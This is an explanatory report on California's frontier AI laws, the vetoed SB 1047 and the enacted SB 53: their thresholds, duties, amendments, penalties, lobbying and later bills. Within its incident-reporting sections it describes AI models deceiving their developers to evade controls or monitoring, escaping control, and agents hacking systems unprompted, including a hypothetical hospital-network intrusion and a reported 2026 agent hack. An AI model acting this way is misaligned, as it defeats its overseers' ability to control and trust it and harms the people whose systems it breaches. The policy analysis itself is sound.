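# Did California's SB 53 settle the question of frontier AI regulation after the veto of SB 1047?

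## What did SB 1047 propose, why was it vetoed, and what would count as settling the matter?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. SB 1047 would have required developers to meet a legal standard of care and undergo outside audits. SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. It requires developers to disclose what they do about safety but does not set how safe they have to be.

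California's AI laws reach further than state laws usually do. Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in autumn 2026 that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. So the fight over SB 1047 was in practice about whether American developers would face binding safety rules at all.

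### How a bill becomes law in California

The Legislature has an 80-member Assembly and a 40-member Senate and, as California Globe explains, meets in two-year sessions. SB 1047 was in the 2023–24 session and SB 53 in the 2025–26 session. In each house, a bill goes to a policy committee, usually a fiscal committee too, and then the full membership. An ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. A bill that spends money or takes effect immediately (an "urgency" bill) needs two-thirds, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. A bill can carry over from the first year to the second if the house where it was introduced passes it by January 31. After August of the second year, the Legislature can pass only a few kinds of bill, including urgency bills, according to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli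 Files*.

The governor normally has 12 days to sign or veto a bill, and it becomes law if he does neither. California Globe says the period is 30 days at the end of a session, because hundreds of bills arrive at once. That is why many of the events in this report happened in September. The Legislature can override a veto within 60 days, again by a two-thirds vote of both houses.

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. According to the tallies in Bustamante's note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Senate passed it 32–1 in May, the Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate then approved the amended bill 30–9. The Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed to override a veto, so the veto would stand unless some of the members who had sat out that vote voted to override.

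### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses, would have applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. It would also have applied to developers who trained a covered model further, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state body called the Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year. The dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and changed only with inflation.

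The bill's requirements depended on its definition of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused either by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition included other harms of comparable gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

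A developer of a covered model would have had to:

- write a safety and security protocol before training began, stating its tests for critical harm, its safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and publish a redacted copy;
- have the ability, also before training, to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning to stop the training run and every copy of the model under its own control;
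- assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records good enough for an outsider to repeat the tests;
- hold the model back from release, and from any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report;
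- report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours.

An incident here meant an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, whether or not anyone was hurt. Examples were the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a critical failure of controls, and a model doing something on its own that no user had requested.

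The Attorney General would have enforced SB 1047 by suing for damages, court orders and civil penalties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, and begun planning for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

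SB 1047 would have let each developer write its own safety protocol and choose its own tests. But the protocol had to meet a duty of "reasonable care" that the developer did not define, and an auditor and eventually a court could find that it fell short. SB 1047 was therefore a safety-testing mandate, though a loose one, and this is its main difference from SB 53.

### Who was for it and who was against

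Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competitiveness. A coalition argued in a letter published by NetChoice (2024) that the bill should have regulated the misuse of models rather than their development. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, worried about open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to modify. Its president, Mark Surman, said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) that a developer could do all the proper safety tests and still be liable for what somebody else made from the model.

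Some critics did not object to regulation but thought Wiener had targeted the wrong harms. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research institute told KQED that lawmakers had spent too much effort on existential risk and too little on discrimination.

On August 15, 2024, before the Assembly had voted, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Newsom to ask for a veto: Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* quotes them as calling it "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on a state bill. According to Roll Call, they argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were still at an early stage, that the bill focused on extreme and hypothetical scenarios while neglecting deepfakes and disinformation, and that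 it put California's economy at risk for very little gain in public safety.

Wiener had meanwhile amended the bill, largely along lines that Anthropic suggested. He dropped a planned new agency, the Frontier Model Division, along with the threat of perjury charges, and narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this and still worried about how the audits would work. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the bill's most prominent opponents, still opposed it. In a second letter, to the Speaker of the Assembly, they argued that the science could not yet support such a restrictive law, but they liked CalCompute, the whistleblower protections, and the public reporting requirements. Those three parts roughly match what SB 53 contained a year later.

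The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* names them all.

### Do the reasons for the veto hold up?

Newsom objected mainly to the bill's use of training cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He thought regulation should be based on a system's actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so, in which case the bill would give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or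 with sensitive data.

The worry about small models has some merit. From 2027, the state agency could have lowered the computing threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold, so a cheaper model that was highly capable in virology would have stayed outside the law however strong the evidence that it was dangerous. But this supports covering more models rather than none. Size is also a practical trigger because SB 1047's duties began before training, when a developer knows how large a model will be but nobody can measure how dangerous it will be.

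The complaint about context is weaker. Context is the right test for software that screens job applicants or sets bail. It does little to address the harms SB 1047 targeted, because one user might ask a general-purpose model to draft emails and another might ask the same model for help with a pathogen. The bill also banned release only where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and drafting emails falls far below that threshold.

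SB 53 counts against the whole objection because it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of a July 2025 draft, shows the threshold still in place, and the law that Newsom signed uses it to define a frontier model. The signed law also reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties are even less likely to reach small, specialized developers. Anyone who defends Newsom by saying that a crude trigger does less damage when it only sets off a duty to publish is conceding that the weight of the duties was the real issue. And by Newsom's own reasoning, a law that covers only the largest models and imposes lighter duties would give the public at least as much false security as SB 1047.

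Newsom also wrote that a solution must rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of where their capabilities are heading, and that SB 1047 did not. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. But accepted tests for critical harm did not exist in 2024, as Lofgren had told Wiener.

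Anthropic concluded from the same facts that rules should let companies choose their methods and give them a strong incentive to find good ones, which is roughly what the amended bill did. Newsom concluded that the state should study the issue first. This was his only objection that time and a report could resolve, and on the day of the veto he named a group of experts to do the study.

Newsom's objection about adaptability was weak. He wanted a framework that keeps pace with the technology, but SB 1047 provided for yearly updates to its computing thresholds and audit rules, and for a yearly review of each developer's protocol, none of which he mentioned.

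The charge that the bill would curtail innovation is harder to judge. Anthropic, which would have had to comply, thought compliance was feasible. The concern about open-source models is more serious. The bill's full shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so publishing a model did not by itself violate it. But the developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not enable critical harm. Nobody knew how a court would interpret that duty, and a cautious company might well have stopped publishing its models.

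Newsom rejected the argument, made by the members of Congress and OpenAI, that he should leave the matter to Washington. He answered that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that safety protocols must be adopted and that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable". He also promised another bill. Wiener's summary was that SB 1047 apparently went both too far and not far enough. The industry had lobbied hard for a veto, which may partly explain the decision, but there is no direct evidence of what moved the governor.

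### Two readings of SB 53

On one reading, SB 53 was that other bill, and it settled the question politically. Once a law on frontier AI exists, legislators who are asked what the state has done can point to it, and companies can ask for time to see how it works before anyone adds to it. Newsom's office pointed to the law in autumn 2026, when Mission Local asked about the veto after OpenAI's AI agents had hacked another company. His spokesperson Tara Gallegos said that the inquiry ignored his signing of SB 53. But she added that the law "was designed to be updated", so even the governor's office did not claim that it was final.

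On the other reading, SB 53 is a first step. Disclosure gives the state definitions, published documents and a channel for incident reports, and later bills can attach stricter duties to these. Anthropic gave a reason to go further in its 2024 letter. Under transparency alone, it argued, a company could declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval, so stronger incentives have to follow. People who regret the veto can also hold this view. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years, an estimate that makes sense only if policy was heading the same way regardless.

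There is also a duller possibility, that SB 53 made little difference either way and that events drove whatever came after it.

Some kinds of evidence can separate these readings better than others:

- Bills introduced and passed. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) counted roughly 50 AI-related bills in that year's Legislature, but most had nothing to do with frontier models, so a raw count says little. Introducing a bill is also cheap. Passage through both houses is better evidence.
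- The duties in those bills. This deserves the most weight. A bill that adjusts a reporting deadline fits either reading. A bill that brings back independent audits, liability or a standard that companies do not set for themselves is hard to square with a closed question, and if it builds on SB 53's own definitions it favors the first-step reading in particular.
- The governor's position. With 54 Assembly votes needed for an override, little becomes law against his will. The baseline is the 2024 message: protocols and enforceable consequences yes, SB 1047's standards no.
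- The companies' positions. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta were opposed and Anthropic was lukewarm. Movement from there counts for more when a company backs a specific text than when it calls for regulation in general, which OpenAI was already doing while it opposed SB 1047.
- Public attention. Wiener's office cited polls with overwhelming support for SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. Attention also rises after an incident whatever the law says, which makes it the weakest evidence of the five.

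For all of them, pressure that was growing before the incidents of summer 2026 would be much better evidence about SB 53 than pressure that appeared only afterwards.

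## What does SB 53 require, and what was given up to get it signed?

### What the governor's experts recommended

The experts whom Newsom named on the day of the veto published their report on June 17, 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. Li had opposed SB 1047, according to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an early September 2025 article on the AI news site Transformer. Newsom therefore had not filled the group with that bill's supporters.

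Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), writing for the group in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, declined to argue for or against any particular bill, but they did address Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 had no empirical basis. They argued that evidence about AI should include modeling, simulation and the history of other industries as well as harms that have already happened, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. They also found that the evidence for some of the worst risks, such as novices getting help with biological weapons and people losing control of AI systems, had grown since the veto, and even since their own draft in March. For example, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The study Newsom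 had asked for gave him more reason to act than he had in 2024.

The report's motto was "trust but verify". Developers know their own models better than anyone else, so the state should use what they know, but someone independent should be able to check their claims. The report based this partly on the history of tobacco companies, which suppressed research on smoking, and energy companies, which had documented the risks of climate change internally. It added that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

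The California Report on Frontier AI Policy called for developers to publish more about where their training data comes from, how they assess and reduce risks, protect model weights, and test before release, and what happens once people use the models. It relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on openness. Their average score was 31 percent for disclosing measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for disclosing effects after release.

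But the authors treated disclosure as a means to accountability that is "often insufficient" without separate checks. A developer can only disclose what it knows, and the authors thought developers alone did not know enough about their models' risks. Outside assessors would be more numerous and more varied than a company's own staff, and would have no commercial ties to it. Publishing their results would also make companies that cut corners stand out. The authors wanted legal protection for these assessors, but acknowledged that commenters on the draft had called outside assessment immature, with few standards and poor access to the models.

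The group proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a passage from this part of the group's report, which describes how incident reporting systems in other industries collect "near misses" as well as injuries and equipment failures. The law Newsom signed excludes most near misses.

The report had little to offer on liability, as Transformer pointed out, and SB 53 creates no new liability for harm done by AI.

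### What the law requires

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The law defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

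The central duty is the frontier AI framework. A large developer has to write one, publish it, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them;
- reducing the risks it finds;
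- reviewing those assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- internal governance to make sure all this happens;
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around its overseers.

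SB 53 lists the topics a developer's safety framework must cover but lets the developer decide how to address them. The developer must set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it chooses those thresholds itself. It must also describe its approach to outside testing, though the law doesn't require it to hire an outside tester. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer may therefore weaken its own rules as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

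Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must give the developer's website, a way to get in touch, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how far third parties were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. Companies can put this information in the system cards that many of them already publish with new models. They can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

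Some of the most serious risks may arise before release, while a company is using a model internally. Large developers must therefore send Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes in writing. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

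SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, but Cal OES only has to review those from developers. It can pass reports on to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, it must also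 produce an anonymized summary each year. The act does not let Cal OES halt a release or order a company to fix anything.

The whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish such an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act or "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

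A large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so the act sets no fine if they fail to report.

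SB 53 also bars California cities and counties from enforcing rules adopted in 2025 or later that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. For incident reporting, Cal OES may designate a federal standard at least equivalent to California's, which developers can then follow instead.

SB 53's update clause requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who the law covers. The clause doesn't tell the department to review the duties, the penalties or the list of incidents, and only the Legislature can act on the department's advice. The Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) described the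 clause more broadly, as yearly recommendations for "appropriate updates to the law".

### What counts as a critical safety incident?

The duty to report depends on a list of four kinds of event, and the wording became important in 2026. As GovBuddy reproduces it, the list covers:

1. anyone accessing, altering or taking a frontier model's weights without authorization, if this "results in death or bodily injury";
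2. actual harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
3. "loss of control" of a frontier model, if somebody is killed or injured as a result;
4. a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around that developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside any evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

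The second item depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which has a high threshold. A frontier model must materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

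Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital company's network without instructions, copies patient records and causes $200 million in damage. The first and third items don't apply because nobody was hurt, and the second doesn't apply because the damage is under $1 billion. The remaining item, deception, applies only if the agent deceives its own developer. If the agent fooled the hospital company but didn't try to hide anything from its developer, the developer has nothing to report under SB 53.

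The deception item is the only one that can apply when no harm has occurred, and it requires several judgment calls. The act does not define "deceptive techniques" or explain how an event demonstrates a materially increased risk. The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deception, so a model that deceives its developer during a test of something else could still trigger a report. The developer makes these judgments first, since Cal OES will often learn of an incident only if the company decides it qualifies.

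### What changed between July and September 2025

SB 53 began as a more modest bill. In July 2025 its official subject line was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", and the Senate had already passed it 37–0. After the working group reported, Wiener changed the bill to bring it closer to the group's recommendations (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*).

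The bill got stronger for a few weeks. At a hearing on July 16, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments and Wiener agreed to them. Developers would have had to disclose their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and whether they could shut a model down. The committee lowered the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It also exempted developers with less than $100 million in revenue, a cutoff Anthropic had recently suggested in its own transparency proposal.

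The July version's most important addition was a yearly independent audit, starting in 2030. The committee compared self-assessment by AI companies to students grading their own exams. It chose a date more than four years away because so few AI auditors existed, and it hoped the requirement would help create a market for them. The auditor would have checked whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and flagged any parts too unclear to check, but would not have judged whether the protocol was good enough. So even with the audit, SB 53 was a transparency bill.

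The audit requirement stayed in the bill for about six weeks. Transformer reported that it was removed at the end of August, when the revenue threshold also rose from $100 million to $500 million. More cuts followed on September 5. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a second hearing on September 11, lists the cuts and gives the reason for them, "to address opposition concerns".

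The best-known cut is the reduction of the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but that comparison is a little misleading. In July the $10 million applied only to a developer that knowingly violated the act, created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and had done so before. A first violation of that kind carried at most $1 million. The maximum was $100,000 for a knowing violation that endangered nobody and $10,000 for an unknowing one, with 30 days to fix a first lapse. The signed law replaced all this with a single limit of $1 million and no grace period. On paper, then, the maximum for an ordinary lapse went up, and trade groups complained about a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. What the bill lost was a serious deterrent for repeat offenders. (The $10 million figure still circulates: the United States Studies Centre gave it in a summary of the signed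 law.)

The whistleblower section was narrowed more. The July text covered employees in general, along with contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers on catastrophic risk, board members and corporate officers. It also protected outside firms that developers hired to assess such risks. The signed law covers only employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents. The September analysis warned that this leaves out third parties such as auditors and "red-teamers", who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53, but that law doesn't help an engineer on another team who sees something dangerous but legal. The working group had singled out risky but legal conduct as a gap in existing protections.

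The list of reportable incidents also shrank. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any theft of model weights, even if no one was hurt, and any loss of control that damaged property. They would also have had to report deception by a model without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. The committee had added a fifth incident, the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The final text omits this requirement, which would have warned the state before any harm occurred.

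Some less noticed changes reduced what the public can see. The July bill required protocols "in specific detail", while the signed law requires only a description of how a developer "approaches" each topic. The bill would also have required developers to explain their reasons for releasing a model and to disclose how much access outside testers got, whether those testers were independent, and what they were not allowed to discuss. The signed law requires summaries and disclosure of the extent of third-party involvement. Assessments of risk from internal use would have been public but are now confidential. The final version also removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a large developer by regulation and gave the Department of Technology its advisory role instead.

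Some changes made the bill stricter. The final text added an explicit duty to comply with the published framework. It also covered frontier developers with revenue below $100 million, which the July amendments would have exempted, though it places only light duties on them.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost | Training above 10^26 operations, revenue above $100 million | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million |
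| Safety standard | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | The developer's own protocol | The developer's own framework |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Developer must disclose whether it can | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Theft of weights with nobody hurt | Reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
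| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats | $10 million for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees | Employees, contractors, advisers and outside assessors | Employees who work on safety incidents |
| Changes to who is covered | State agency can update computing thresholds | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on advice |

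### Did the concessions work?

The changes did not win over the trade associations. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet thanked Wiener for them in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in September. They also asked for 60 days to correct violations, clearer limits on responsibility for models that other companies had modified, and no special whistleblower rules for AI.

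The trade groups' strongest point was that SB 53's revenue threshold departs from the working group's report, and they were right. The working group had advised against thresholds based on the size of the developer because small companies can build powerful and risky models, and it gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. But the threshold also reduced the law's burden on startups, which had been a main complaint against SB 1047. The Legislature partly conceded the trade groups' point in the law's findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

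The developers were easier to satisfy. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September. In its letter of support, it praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also argued that competition could tempt companies to cut back on voluntary safety work, and that a legal duty would keep them all at the same level. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, drew the same contrast after the signing, The Hill reported. This was a noticeable shift from 2024, when Anthropic warned that transparency alone would not hold companies to good practices. SB 53 addresses part of that worry by requiring companies to follow the practices they declare, but those practices can still be weak.

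On August 11, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer described this as a free pass for companies that followed looser rules elsewhere. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to reduce the number of bills. The signed law gives OpenAI much less than it asked for. It allows a federal alternative only for incident reporting, and only if the federal standard is at least equivalent. OpenAI still said it was pleased that California had created a "critical path toward harmonization" with Washington, according to Lima-Strong, and Meta called the law "a positive step", though neither company had championed the bill.

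CCIA and another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, asked Newsom to veto the bill, although some of these companies were among their members. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz liked the provisions for startups but said the law "misses an important mark by regulating how the technology is developed", an objection that would apply to almost any law on frontier models. He said the federal government should lead instead.

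The cuts coincided with one developer's endorsement and two others' acquiescence, whereas Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047 in 2024. It is unclear whether the cuts caused this change, because SB 53 was already far milder than SB 1047 in July, and the companies might have accepted the audits, which were years away. It is also unclear which cuts Newsom wanted. In the statement published by the Office of the Governor, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", which suggests that Newsom's staff helped shape the text. There was also political pressure. Transformer reported that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties over the previous year, and that Meta and a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had set up new political committees to oppose AI regulation.

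### Was SB 53 hollowed out?

Several publications described SB 53 as weak or tailored to industry. Transformer wrote that the bill was more "trust" than "verify" because, without audits, catching a company that broke its promises would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, which the political arm of the newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, had sponsored. KQED's headline was *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

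Wiener defended SB 53 by describing it as a transparency law and SB 1047 as a liability law, the United States Studies Centre reports. On this view, it makes little sense to judge SB 53 by which parts of SB 1047 it lacks, because it was an attempt to enact the working group's advice. In his statement for the September hearing, he said the bill would show that "safety does not stifle success". The bill's sponsors had argued in July that it would make voluntary commitments legally binding and gather more evidence about risks that were still uncertain.

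The defense holds up when SB 53 is compared with SB 1047, but it is much weaker when the final bill is compared with its own July draft, which was also a transparency law and was closer to the working group's advice. The group had asked for outside verification, protection for outside evaluators and broader whistleblower rules. The final bill dropped the first two and narrowed the third. Without auditors, enforcement depends more on whistleblowers, but the same negotiations reduced the number of people who can safely become one. The group's leaders were measured at the signing, saying that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

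Dropping the audits also removed a check on vague frameworks, a consequence that got less attention. Since a company can now be fined for breaking its framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep it vague. Under the July draft, the auditor would have flagged any passage too unclear to check, and the requirement for "specific detail" would also have helped. The signed law has neither, so a specific promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. SB 53 gives companies little reason to be specific, though public criticism and competition for customers may still push them to be.

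Still, "hollowed out" overstates the losses. Before SB 53, no law specifically required developers to follow their published safety policies. Now the Attorney General can sue a large developer for abandoning its policy or lying about it. The act also leaves existing rights and remedies intact, and Transformer noted that the published frameworks could help courts in ordinary lawsuits decide what reasonable care means for an AI company.

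Supporters made larger claims. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor, called SB 53 "a notable win for California and the AI industry as a whole", and Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight California called it a "key victory" for the movement to hold technology companies accountable. The bill creates a consortium to design CalCompute, but only if the Legislature provides money. The Economic Security Project (2025), whose California affiliate co-sponsored the bill, announced that it "creates CalCompute".

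Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, told Transformer before the final vote that SB 53 was probably worth having, but he doubted it would calm anyone. He said mandatory disclosures about biological risk would not make the average American trust AI companies more. If he was right, SB 53 was unlikely to relieve much public pressure for further rules.

Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, presented the law as complete. He wrote that it would establish "state-level oversight" of advanced AI and strengthen the state's ability to monitor and respond to critical safety incidents. He also offered it as a blueprint for places beyond California. He asked the Legislature only to monitor federal action and, if national standards were adopted, to align California's law with them while keeping the "high bar" of SB 53. He did not mention audits, liability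 or testing standards, and nothing he had written by September 2025 suggested that he would ask for more himself.

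## Did legislative and public pressure for stronger rules fall after the signing?

For about nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, California's legislators mostly left frontier developers alone. They kept proposing strict AI rules, some requiring outside audits, but these covered chatbots that talk to children and software that makes important decisions about people. Pressure on frontier developers fell, though it is hard to say how much SB 53 contributed.

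### How many bills went further than SB 53?

Two lists make it possible to count the bills. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for a July 1 hearing, reviews the bills from the 2025–26 session that provided for an independent audit at some stage. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which the law firm last updated on August 3, covers bills that restrict AI developers in California and four other states. The tracker is selective, so a minor bill could be missing from both lists.

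A bill counts here if it would have required frontier developers, as such, to test their models against an outside standard, submit to an audit or pay for harm. Neither list has a new California bill from the first half of 2026 that meets this test. SB 813, which was pending throughout that period, would have set up standards for outside assessors without requiring any developer to hire one. The bill most likely to have been wrongly left out is Senator Christopher Cabaldon's SB 1159, because its title, "Artificial intelligence: transparency and governance", is broad enough to cover such requirements.

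Legislators were clearly still willing to tell AI companies how their products must behave. Steptoe lists seven California bills as restrictions on developers and deployers. They deal with copyrighted training data, customer service chatbots, users in crisis, moving personal data between services, toys, and (in two cases) labels for AI-generated content. Some were quite strict. AB 1988 would have required a chatbot operator to suspend a conversation if a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, until a human moderator reviewed it.

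They had not given up on audits either, as the committee's list shows:

| Bill | Introduced | Who would have been audited | Position on July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 2025 | Large frontier developers | Law, without the audit |
| AB 1018 | 2025 | Developers of systems used for "consequential decisions" about people | Audit still in the bill; awaiting a Senate vote |
| SB 503 | 2025 | Developers of health care AI | Audit only in an earlier version; awaiting an Assembly vote |
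| AB 1064 | 2025 | Developers of AI products for children | Audit in an earlier version; vetoed |
| SB 243 | 2025 | Operators of companion chatbots | Law, without the audit |
| AB 2023 and SB 1119 | 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Audit in both bills; each had passed its first house |

According to the committee, no bill with an AI audit requirement had yet become law in California. SB 53 lost its audit requirement in the same session as several bills on other subjects, so the cuts were not limited to frontier AI.

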